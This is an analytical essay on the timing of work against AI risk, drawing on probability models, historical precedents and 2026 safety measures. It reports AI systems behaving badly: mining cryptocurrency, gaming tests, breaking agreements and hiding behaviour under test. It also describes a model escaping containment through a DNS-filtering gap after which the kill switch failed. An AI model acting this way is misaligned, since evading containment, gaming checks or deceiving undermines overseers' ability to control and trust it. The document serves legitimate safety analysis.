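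The argument depends on early work being of some use, and most of the dispute is about whether it is. The argument also leaves open how much work should start early.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, doubted that early work would be useful. In an interview from early 2015, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined that people had settled Mars centuries from now and polluted it so badly that many were dying. If someone asked how he could not care about them, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it. According to Fortune (2016), he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

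Ng claimed that dangerous AI was probably centuries away and that nobody could yet do useful work on it. The first claim now looks weak, since some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers within about a year. The second is harder to dismiss, because it could be true even if the danger were only ten years away.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied, in slides for a Future of Life Institute (2017) conference, that the situation was more like spending billions to move humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". Overcrowding would develop over generations, so settlers could see it coming and respond, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day. Ng's comparison fits AI better if people would lose control slowly enough to notice and recover, and Russell's if they would lose it in one irreversible step.

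Russell also asked when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. The answer depends on how long it takes to deflect the asteroid. If it takes 15 years, they can safely wait until 2051. With AI there is no known date to count back from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also quotes Russell comparing people who hope the danger will never materialise to a driver heading for a cliff who expects to run out of petrol before reaching it.

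Conn gave Ng a simpler answer, that overpopulation is already an issue on Earth and a solution found now would save trouble later. This reply works only for research that also helps with present systems, as some AI safety research does.

### Ord's five considerations

Ng and Russell both spoke of early work as if it were all of one kind. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked which kinds of work gain or lose value by being done early. Of the five considerations he described, nearsightedness favours working late and the other four favour working early.

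*Nearsightedness* means that distant threats are hard to see clearly. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that regulation mattered more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

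*Course setting* means correcting the direction of a large effort. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills. If it trains 100 people a year, finding the mistake after two years instead of ten spares 800 people the wrong training.

*Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. A charity that learns to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 benefits in every later year, so it should learn as soon as it can.

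*Growth* means using work now to obtain more work later. Money invested at a real return of 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Ord thinks recruiting people can bring a much higher return, and that one early hour of it could yield a hundred hours later. That would require growth of about 20% a year for 25 years (1.2²⁵ ≈ 95). Such growth slows once the most easily persuaded people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

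*Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If protecting against AI takes a long series of discoveries, each building on the last, researchers have to start early. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would justify starting a little early but not decades ahead.

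Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to the same hour of later research, an early hour spent on growth is worth a hundred times an early hour of specific research. He therefore recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leaving most specific research until afterwards.

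He made exceptions for early research that can show whether a risk is credible, or earn the subject enough academic respect to attract other researchers. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's copy of the essay went further, arguing that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like talking. The reader also argued that hands-on work teaches things that no amount of planning would, and that a movement that saves its effort for later may no longer exist by then.

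### A worked example

A small model shows how much serial depth could matter. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose that the protective work takes ten years, in steps that have to follow one another, and that the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years. The work succeeds if researchers finish it before the system arrives. If they start after a delay of *s* years, they finish in year *s* + 10, and their chance of success is

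P = (20 − (*s* + 10))/20 = (10 − *s*)/20

Work that starts now has a 50% chance of success. Each year of delay lowers that chance by five percentage points, so work that starts in five years has a 25% chance. People who wait for a clear sign never succeed if the sign comes only three years before the system arrives.

Early researchers may also be wrong about what the system will be like. Suppose that their first five years of work stay relevant with probability *r*, and that otherwise they throw it away and start again in year five. Their chance of success is then

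*r* × 50% + (1 − *r*) × 25% = 25% + *r* × 25%

Even if *r* is zero, people who started early are as likely to succeed as people who waited, and they have lost only what they put into the first five years. If *r* is 0.1, their chance of success is 27.5%.

A gain of 2.5 percentage points can still be worth having. Say there is a 1% chance that the system would take everything unless the work was ready, and again value the loss at $100 trillion. The early start is then worth

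0.025 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $25 billion

or $5 billion for each of the five early years.

This result depends on the researchers noticing their mistake by year five. If they notice only in year ten, they have no time to start again, and their chance of success is *r* × 50%. People who wait until year five and then choose the right approach succeed 25% of the time, so starting early is better only if *r* is above one half. Early work can therefore leave people worse off than if they had waited, because careers, grants and laws built around a wrong guess are hard to change. Noticing the mistake in year five instead of year ten can raise the chance of success by up to 25 percentage points, which is a strong reason to do Ord's course setting early.

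### If only three years remain

Now suppose the system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years. The ten-year project cannot succeed no matter when it starts. Only short projects can finish in time, and a delay does them much more harm.

| Length of the work | 20-year window, start now | 20-year window, start in a year | 3-year window, start now | 3-year window, start in a year |
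|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 97.5% | 92.5% | 83% | 50% |
| 1 year | 95% | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 years | 90% | 85% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 years | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% |

For projects that can still finish, a year's delay loses 33 percentage points in the short window, compared with five in the long one. When the deadline is short, there is therefore more reason to start short projects immediately and none to start long ones.

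Hiring more people would not get the ten-year project done in three years. Suppose each step is a year-long study, and researchers need the results of one study to design the next. Ten teams could run ten versions of the first study at once, but none could begin the second until the first was over. If people could divide up four of the ten years' work, an unlimited staff would cut the project to six years. The chance of success would rise to 70% in the twenty-year window but remain zero in the three-year one.

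More people can also help by trying several approaches at once. If a single team has a 20% chance of choosing an approach that stays relevant, its chance of success in the twenty-year window is 30%. If four teams choose independently, the chance that at least one approach stays relevant is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, which raises the chance of success to about 40%. This works only if the teams try different approaches, and researchers in a fashionable field often choose similar ones.

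### Reasons to wait

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs Anthropic, thinks it would have made little sense to slow AI down in 2023. AI systems at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that studying them to solve the alignment problem would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he asks what people would have done with the extra time. In the model's terms, he thinks *r* was close to zero.

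That may be right for research that depends on how a system behaves. The system's design matters much less for other questions, such as who can order a company to stop training a model, how one country could check that another had stopped, and whether a court could freeze the assets of a company run by AI. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to work on all of these. Ord makes a similar point about money, political influence and supporters, which people can redirect once they know what they need. But a law can be written for the wrong kind of system, so this argument is strongest for powers and skills with many possible uses.

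Waiting might also save effort, because better AI could later do the same research much faster. Suppose that from year five AI speeds up the work in the twenty-year example fivefold. People who wait until then finish two years later, in year seven, and succeed 65% of the time. People who start now have five years' work left at that point, finish it in one year and succeed 70% of the time. Starting early still helps, but it raises the chance of success by five percentage points instead of 25.

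The same AI would probably speed up the development of dangerous systems too. If everything after year five happens five times as fast, the remaining 15 years of the window shrink to three. The chances stay at 50% for starting now and 25% for waiting. The prospect of better AI therefore weakens the case for starting early only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up AI development.

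People would also have to be able to trust the AI that does the research. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace their best researchers. They expect people to end up in an extremely bad position if such a system were misaligned and carried out the next round of self-improvement. Before handing over safety research, people need a reliable way to check the results that doesn't depend on the AI that produced them.

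In the 2016 discussion that Conn hosted, Amodei gave another reason for leaving distant problems alone. He was glad that someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he preferred "problems that we can attack empirically today". With such problems, researchers could guess that a system had a certain fault, test it, find that the guess was only partly right, and try again. He hoped that solving present problems, such as systems that cheat their way to a reward, would help researchers understand later ones.

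This argument is about which early work to do, and doesn't require anyone to wait. Researchers who test their work learn within months if they are on the wrong track, which avoids the worst outcome in the model, where they find out in year ten. Testing can also attract people to the field, as Ord had hoped early research would. Oren Etzioni, a public critic of worries about long-term AI risk, praised *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei thought such critics had mainly been put off by the vagueness of earlier discussion.

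However, researchers cannot directly test how a system would behave once nobody could switch it off. They have to rely on theory or artificial situations, which leave more room for error.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

A more radical objection is that some safety measures make matters worse. The philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would not prevent the fall but would let her climb higher first, so that she died instead of breaking a few bones.

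Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure, for three reasons. First, safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches. Second, it requires increasing precision, while causing damage does not. Third, even if safety usually keeps up with the danger, it will sometimes fall behind. One such lapse is enough for disaster, and the later it comes, the more powerful the AI will be.

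The argument compares a small early failure with a large later one, so a great deal depends on what people would do after the small one. As an illustration, suppose that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one ten million. Let *s* be the probability that the early failure leads people to prevent the later one, and *q* the probability that a safety measure prevents both. If the measure fails, it only postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful. Expected deaths are then

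without the measure: 10,000 + (1 − *s*) × 10 million

with the measure: (1 − *q*) × 10 million

The measure makes things worse only if *s* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001, which means a small disaster would have to be more likely to prevent a large one than the safety measure is.

Letting an early failure happen might be worthwhile if it shocked governments into acting. But Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would learn quickly enough from an accident, because the same fallible people and organisations would have to apply the lessons. Those doubts lower *s* as well as *q*, so they weaken the case for letting the failure happen.

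Some measures do not work like chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because they make climbing easier and also give the climber something to grab as she falls. Monitoring that catches misbehaviour in weak systems reveals problems while the damage is small. A limit on how powerful AI may become is like keeping the climber near the ground. The paper mentions bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument, and both would need early planning.

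Their objection is still a useful warning about measures that only hide a problem. ROME's developers, for example, trained the agent on safe responses after it had mined cryptocurrency on their servers. If the training taught it to avoid misusing resources, they made it safer. If it learned only to avoid misuse that a firewall can detect, they lost an early warning and became more confident about building something stronger. Early work on how to tell these two cases apart would make later safety training less likely to just hide the problem.

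### What still counts as early in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so Tadepalli's doubts about how much of the speedup AI caused apply to this forecast too.

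The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model at that time gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup the group inferred three months later. Such large revisions are good evidence that nobody knows the arrival date.

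In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of plausible arrival dates for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, about 20% within five, and 10% that it takes more than a century. He wrote this before METR's assessment, so he may expect it sooner now.

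Ord warns against picking a convenient date from the range. If a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the 80% chance that it won't is no excuse for doing nothing. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until the system is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

A planner could average the two forecasts, although they concern slightly different systems. For a project due at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' range gives a 35–65% chance of finishing before AI outperforms top experts. Ord's figures give a chance of over 90%, so the average is at least 63–78%. For a five-year project, Ord's figures give an 80% chance, so the average would be 40% even if the other forecast gave no chance.

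A project can still be worth doing if its chance of finishing in time is halved, because, as Ord points out, someone's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that when people's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival. Giving the November forecast equal weight would lower that proportion, but not to zero.

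The near dates change which work is worth starting. At 20% growth a year, an hour spent on recruitment yields about 95 hours after 25 years but only 1.7 after three. The smaller return would rarely justify postponing direct research. It is also easier now to foresee which research will be useful, because researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones than any that existed in 2014. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. By Ord's original reasoning, it is now time for specialist research. When time is short, the best projects are those that can finish in months, such as testing whether monitoring catches a model that hides what it is doing.

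Slowing AI development has the same effect in the model as starting earlier, because it moves every possible arrival date back. In the three-year window, a one-year delay raises a two-year project's chance of success from 33% to 67%. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If every leading developer did the same and this moved all the arrival dates back by six weeks, the project's chance would rise by about four percentage points. A delay by one company would help less, since a rival might build the dangerous system first.

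Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would go through six more generations of Claude. At 14 days each, the pauses would add up to 12 weeks, enough to finish a short study but not a two-year project.

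Longer projects still make sense as a bet on the later dates, but they need to suit a world that may look very different. Ord notes that by 2035 other companies might lead the field, unemployment might be in double digits, and nobody can say who will govern the United States. Training researchers or founding a new field would probably still be useful then, but a plan that depends on one company or the present administration probably would not. He also warns against staking a movement's reputation on a single year. If 2027 passes without upheaval, people who predicted it may be ignored in 2035.

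## How earlier planning turned out, and what is being prepared now

People have tried before to prepare for dangerous technologies and natural disasters, and their results can help us judge the argument for starting early. Well-documented attempts include a plan to keep nuclear research secret, a conference on genetic engineering and a search for asteroids.

### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, who had just fled from the Nazis to England, began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a nucleus hit by one neutron gave off two, the two could hit further nuclei and release four. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

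Szilárd patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilárd proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilárd had expected this, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

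Scientists in Germany split uranium at the end of 1938. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming one would happen and preparing for it.

In the spring of 1939 Szilárd's plan almost worked. Fermi's group at Columbia University held back its papers on the neutrons released by fission, two prominent British physicists promised support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to stop publishing. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Szilárd had written to Joliot in February that a cable might follow, then sent nothing for weeks. An American news release also wrongly described the French results as confirming earlier American work, so the research no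 longer seemed secret. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Their paper prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

The plan succeeded a year later, as the German army was defeating France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject. Fermi had by then reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and relied on deuterium instead of carbon, but they never had enough of this rare form of hydrogen.

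According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), its researcher Katja Grace concluded that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939. Roosevelt's government set up a committee in response, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

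Szilárd's early thinking still had some value. None of the physical mechanisms he was considering in 1935 would have worked, but his plan for secrecy did not depend on the mechanism, so he could reuse and improve it in 1939. For example, he added that journals should record the date of a withheld paper so that its authors would not lose credit. This supports the view that people can prepare agreements and powers before they know what the dangerous technology will look like. It also shows that such preparation achieves little until others see the danger.

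### The danger that Asilomar prepared for

In 1972 Paul Berg's team at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but stopped after another scientist objected that it might spread. A year later, new methods let scientists combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend some of these experiments, and everyone complied.

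The suspension gave them time to hold a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants drew up safety guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and ruled out a few. The US National Institutes of Health made compliance a condition of funding, and companies followed the rules voluntarily.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that the feared dangers were almost non-existent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The guidelines nevertheless improved laboratory safety, which had suffered as researchers without training in handling microbes rushed into the field. They also became looser as evidence of safety accumulated, so most of the burden of the false alarm was temporary.

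It is harder to tell whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape destroys civilisation. Precautions against an irreversible loss, such as an AI taking sole control, therefore have to be far more reliable than precautions against a loss that can happen repeatedly.

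Asilomar is weak evidence about planning decades ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The participants were respected scientists who could stop their own experiments and wanted to resume them. Grace doubts that they would have shut down a whole area of research because of a moderate, unproven risk.

### The search for asteroids

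The asteroid search is a better example of patient work on a distant risk. In 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars in its atmosphere, some larger than the Earth. In 1998, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years, because an object that size could cause a global catastrophe if it hit the Earth. According to Astronomy (2025), astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, about 20% of the total.

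NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, more than two years late. Landis, Johnson and Fast explain in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA never got the six new telescopes it had proposed in the early 1990s, which would have cost about $50 million, and modified little-used older ones instead. By August 2025, astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, about 95% of the total, with an estimated 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

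NASA has done less well on the next goal. In 2005 Congress told it to find, by 2020, 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are big enough to devastate a region. By August 2025 it had found 11,373, or about 45%, with about 14,000 still to find. A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should reach the 90% goal within 10 to 12 years of starting work. But the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a shortage of funds delayed the telescope's launch from 2026 to 2028 and helped to raise its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. If it launches in 2028 and works as planned, NASA will meet the goal 18 to 20 years late.

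An asteroid on course to hit Earth has to be deflected as well as found. NASA showed in 2022 that deflection is possible by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that NASA has no such spacecraft ready to use.

The asteroid search has so far established the orbits of most of the objects that could end civilisation, and astronomers can rule out an impact by those objects for the foreseeable future. This was possible only because astronomers could recognise an asteroid and predict its path. AI researchers have no comparable way to predict whether a system will one day try to seize control. The asteroid search is therefore good evidence that governments can pay for protection against a rare disaster, and that they may take decades to do it, but weak evidence that early research on AI will succeed.

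### Which cases people remember

These cases are famous partly because they had results. Grace notes that the actions at Asilomar mostly achieved their immediate aims, but that this is to be expected because people picked them out afterwards for being important.

Selective memory can make early warnings look much more successful than they were. Suppose experts give 100 early warnings, and five lead to useful action. If historians remember those five and ten of the others, a third of the remembered warnings will look successful, although the true rate is 5%. Historians can also underestimate the rate, because a disaster that somebody quietly prevented may go unrecorded.

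Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases where private actors limited a dangerous technology with little help from governments. It found only six that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Szilárd's plan and Asilomar. Such efforts seem more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, the government might otherwise step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them.

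AI now meets some of these conditions. Respected scientists have warned about it, and few companies can train the largest models. But journal editors have little power over companies that can publish their own work or keep it secret. The nearest equivalents to Breit's committee would be the firms that make advanced chips or run large data centres, because developers cannot easily do without them.

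### What AI researchers foresaw in 2015 and 2016

AI safety has its own record of early planning. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They divided the technical work into four parts:

- *Verification*: whether the system meets its specification.
- *Validity*: whether a system that meets its specification could still do harm.
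- *Security*: whether outsiders can manipulate it.
- *Control*: whether people can still correct it once it is running.

Earlier researchers warned that a system pursuing a task has reason to avoid anything that would stop it, such as being switched off. They also suggested research on how to contain AI systems that might behave dangerously, though they noted that containment might be very difficult in general. Developers now test whether models resist shutdown and keep experimental models in closed computing environments.

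Earlier planners who hoped to verify AI systems assumed a different kind of AI. Engineers can prove that a small, carefully written operating system meets its specification, because people wrote every line and can state what each part should do. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a formal specification of good behaviour to check them against. Theoretical work on agents that prove each change to their own code safe before making it also had little to do with the systems developers later built.

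*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the following year, stayed closer to existing machine learning. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, and something like each has since appeared in real systems or tests.

| Problem | With the cleaning robot | What researchers have since observed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster | ROME mined cryptocurrency, which none of its tasks required |
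| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | Models game the tests that grade them |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask its owner about every object | An AI judge read 2,800 administrator tasks, and people checked only the 51 it flagged |
| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | One of OpenAI's models got out of its training environment |
| Distributional shift | Uses habits from an office in a factory | Opus 5 had a low rate of deception in ordinary tests but broke 11 agreements in a simulated market |

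This is a good record, though the categories are broad enough that almost any failure would fit one of them. A stricter test is whether the research led to anything useful. Much of the work on side effects tried to give a robot a general penalty for changing its surroundings, because it would not otherwise know that vases matter. Language models learn from human writing that people don't want their vases broken. Their developers have to make sure the models act on that knowledge, and a general penalty has contributed little to this.

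Work on oversight had a much greater effect. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows instructions. This suggests that early researchers were better off studying how people could give machines a goal than guessing how the machines would work inside.

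The five problems also don't include a system recognising a test and deliberately hiding what it would otherwise do. Developers have to worry about this now because it could make the results of other safety tests misleading.

### Whether the warnings started the race

ChatGPT also set off a commercial race, so the method that made AI more obedient probably also sped up its development. Critics go further and argue that people who warned about AI helped create the companies most likely to build a dangerous system.

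There is direct evidence for this charge. Two of the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to found it and had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, and John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI.

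Altman's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he runs a company that people accuse of recklessness and was writing about one of its harshest critics. The main technical advances also had causes other than fear of superintelligence. In 2012 a neural network running on graphics processors won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began to compete for researchers who could build such systems. In 2017 Google researchers who wanted better machine translation designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

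The warnings probably influenced who founded the leading companies and may have brought powerful AI forward somewhat, but did not make it possible. Whether starting early was still better than waiting depends on how far they moved the dates. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, bringing every arrival date forward by two years lowers the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 40%, which is still better than the 25% chance for people who started five years later with the dates unchanged. If the warnings brought the dates forward by more than five years, the harm outweighed the benefit of the head start.

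Szilárd took a similar risk when he told Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were possible. Grace found that the resulting committee did not speed up the American programme, so a warning need not speed up a technology's development, even when it reaches someone with the power to build it.

### Preparations in December 2026

Companies and governments have begun to prepare for AI systems that gain resources or escape correction. Their measures address different parts of the scenario, and some are binding while others are voluntary.

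| Measure | Part of the scenario | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an AI system's access and permissions | Gaining resources | Published advice |
| OpenAI's containment and shutdown rules | Gaining access, and escaping control | In force, but voluntary |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Escaping notice | Under way, but voluntary |
| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Gaining a decisive lead | Proposal |
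| EU and Californian rules for developers | Escaping notice and control | In force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building a system able to take over | US bill |
| Manchester Compact | Escaping human oversight | Proposal |
| US state laws that deny AI legal personhood | Owning resources | In force in some states |

Most of these measures are meant to keep a system from gaining resources or to ensure people can stop it. They do little to change its goals. Changing those still depends on training and on research into what models have learned.

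### How much control is lost

Rules about losing control of AI need to define it, and existing definitions vary widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compare several. One US Senate bill would cover any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which describes much faulty software. Under a consensus statement from researchers who met in Singapore, control is lost only when people have no clear path to regaining it. A government using the first definition would raise many false alarms, and one using the second might not recognise a loss of control until it was too late to act.

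Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop:

- *Deviation*: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control*: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control*: an event of the greatest severity that is also permanent, such as human extinction.

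On the scale from Stix and colleagues, ROME's cryptocurrency mining would be a deviation. Sole control by an AI system is harder to classify if people survive it. It is not bounded, because it is permanent, but Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. A government that adopted the scale unchanged would have no category for a world in which people lived comfortably but could never again overrule the system in charge.

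Their advice for the present focuses on a system's surroundings, because nobody yet understands well enough which abilities and tendencies make a system dangerous. Developers and users should ask where they are deploying the system, what it could do there and what they have authorised it to do. A shopping agent, for example, might be deployed in a customer's household, with a connected bank card and permission to spend up to a certain amount. It should have only the access and permissions its task requires.

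Limits on individual users would not be enough, though. If each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users let it spend $500, the copies together could move $1.25 billion without exceeding anyone's limit. To restrain a system that acts through many accounts, the company would also need to limit the accounts' combined spending and detect when the copies act together.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to erode such restrictions. They think society will eventually reach a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely. They recommend emergency plans, monitoring and tests to prevent such a trigger from causing loss of control. These measures would have to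 work indefinitely, which is a strong reason to avoid handing over the permissions in the first place.

### OpenAI's escape in September

OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to contain AI systems. Earlier in 2026, its AI agents escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its security, but not enough, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

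On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, and that the kill switch then failed. Closed networks often let DNS requests through because ordinary software needs them, and a program can hide data in the names it looks up. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

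The incident is the clearest example so far of an AI system getting past both a barrier and an off switch. A model trained to solve problems may treat a blocked connection as another problem to solve, so the incident is not evidence of a plan to take resources, although a system with such a plan could use the same gap.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

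The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If OpenAI took a day to notice that a model had escaped, the model would have nearly 2,500 times as long to act before the order as after it. A fast off switch is therefore most valuable when monitoring detects trouble quickly, which was Wiener's point about feedback. The switch also has to reach every copy of the model, including any it has made on other people's computers.

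OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

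In November OpenAI also let in outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Outsiders who see the company's systems directly are more likely to notice a problem that its staff have reason to overlook, but these assessors cannot order the company to stop.

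### Limits that companies propose for themselves

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

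If it worked, this would make it harder for one system to get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. The companies would first need a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's loss, so limiting one limits the other. Four days later Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing its own figures and offering to work together, but he warned that companies could easily game the measure. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which the measure leaves out, so a system could become more dangerous while its perplexity still looked safe.

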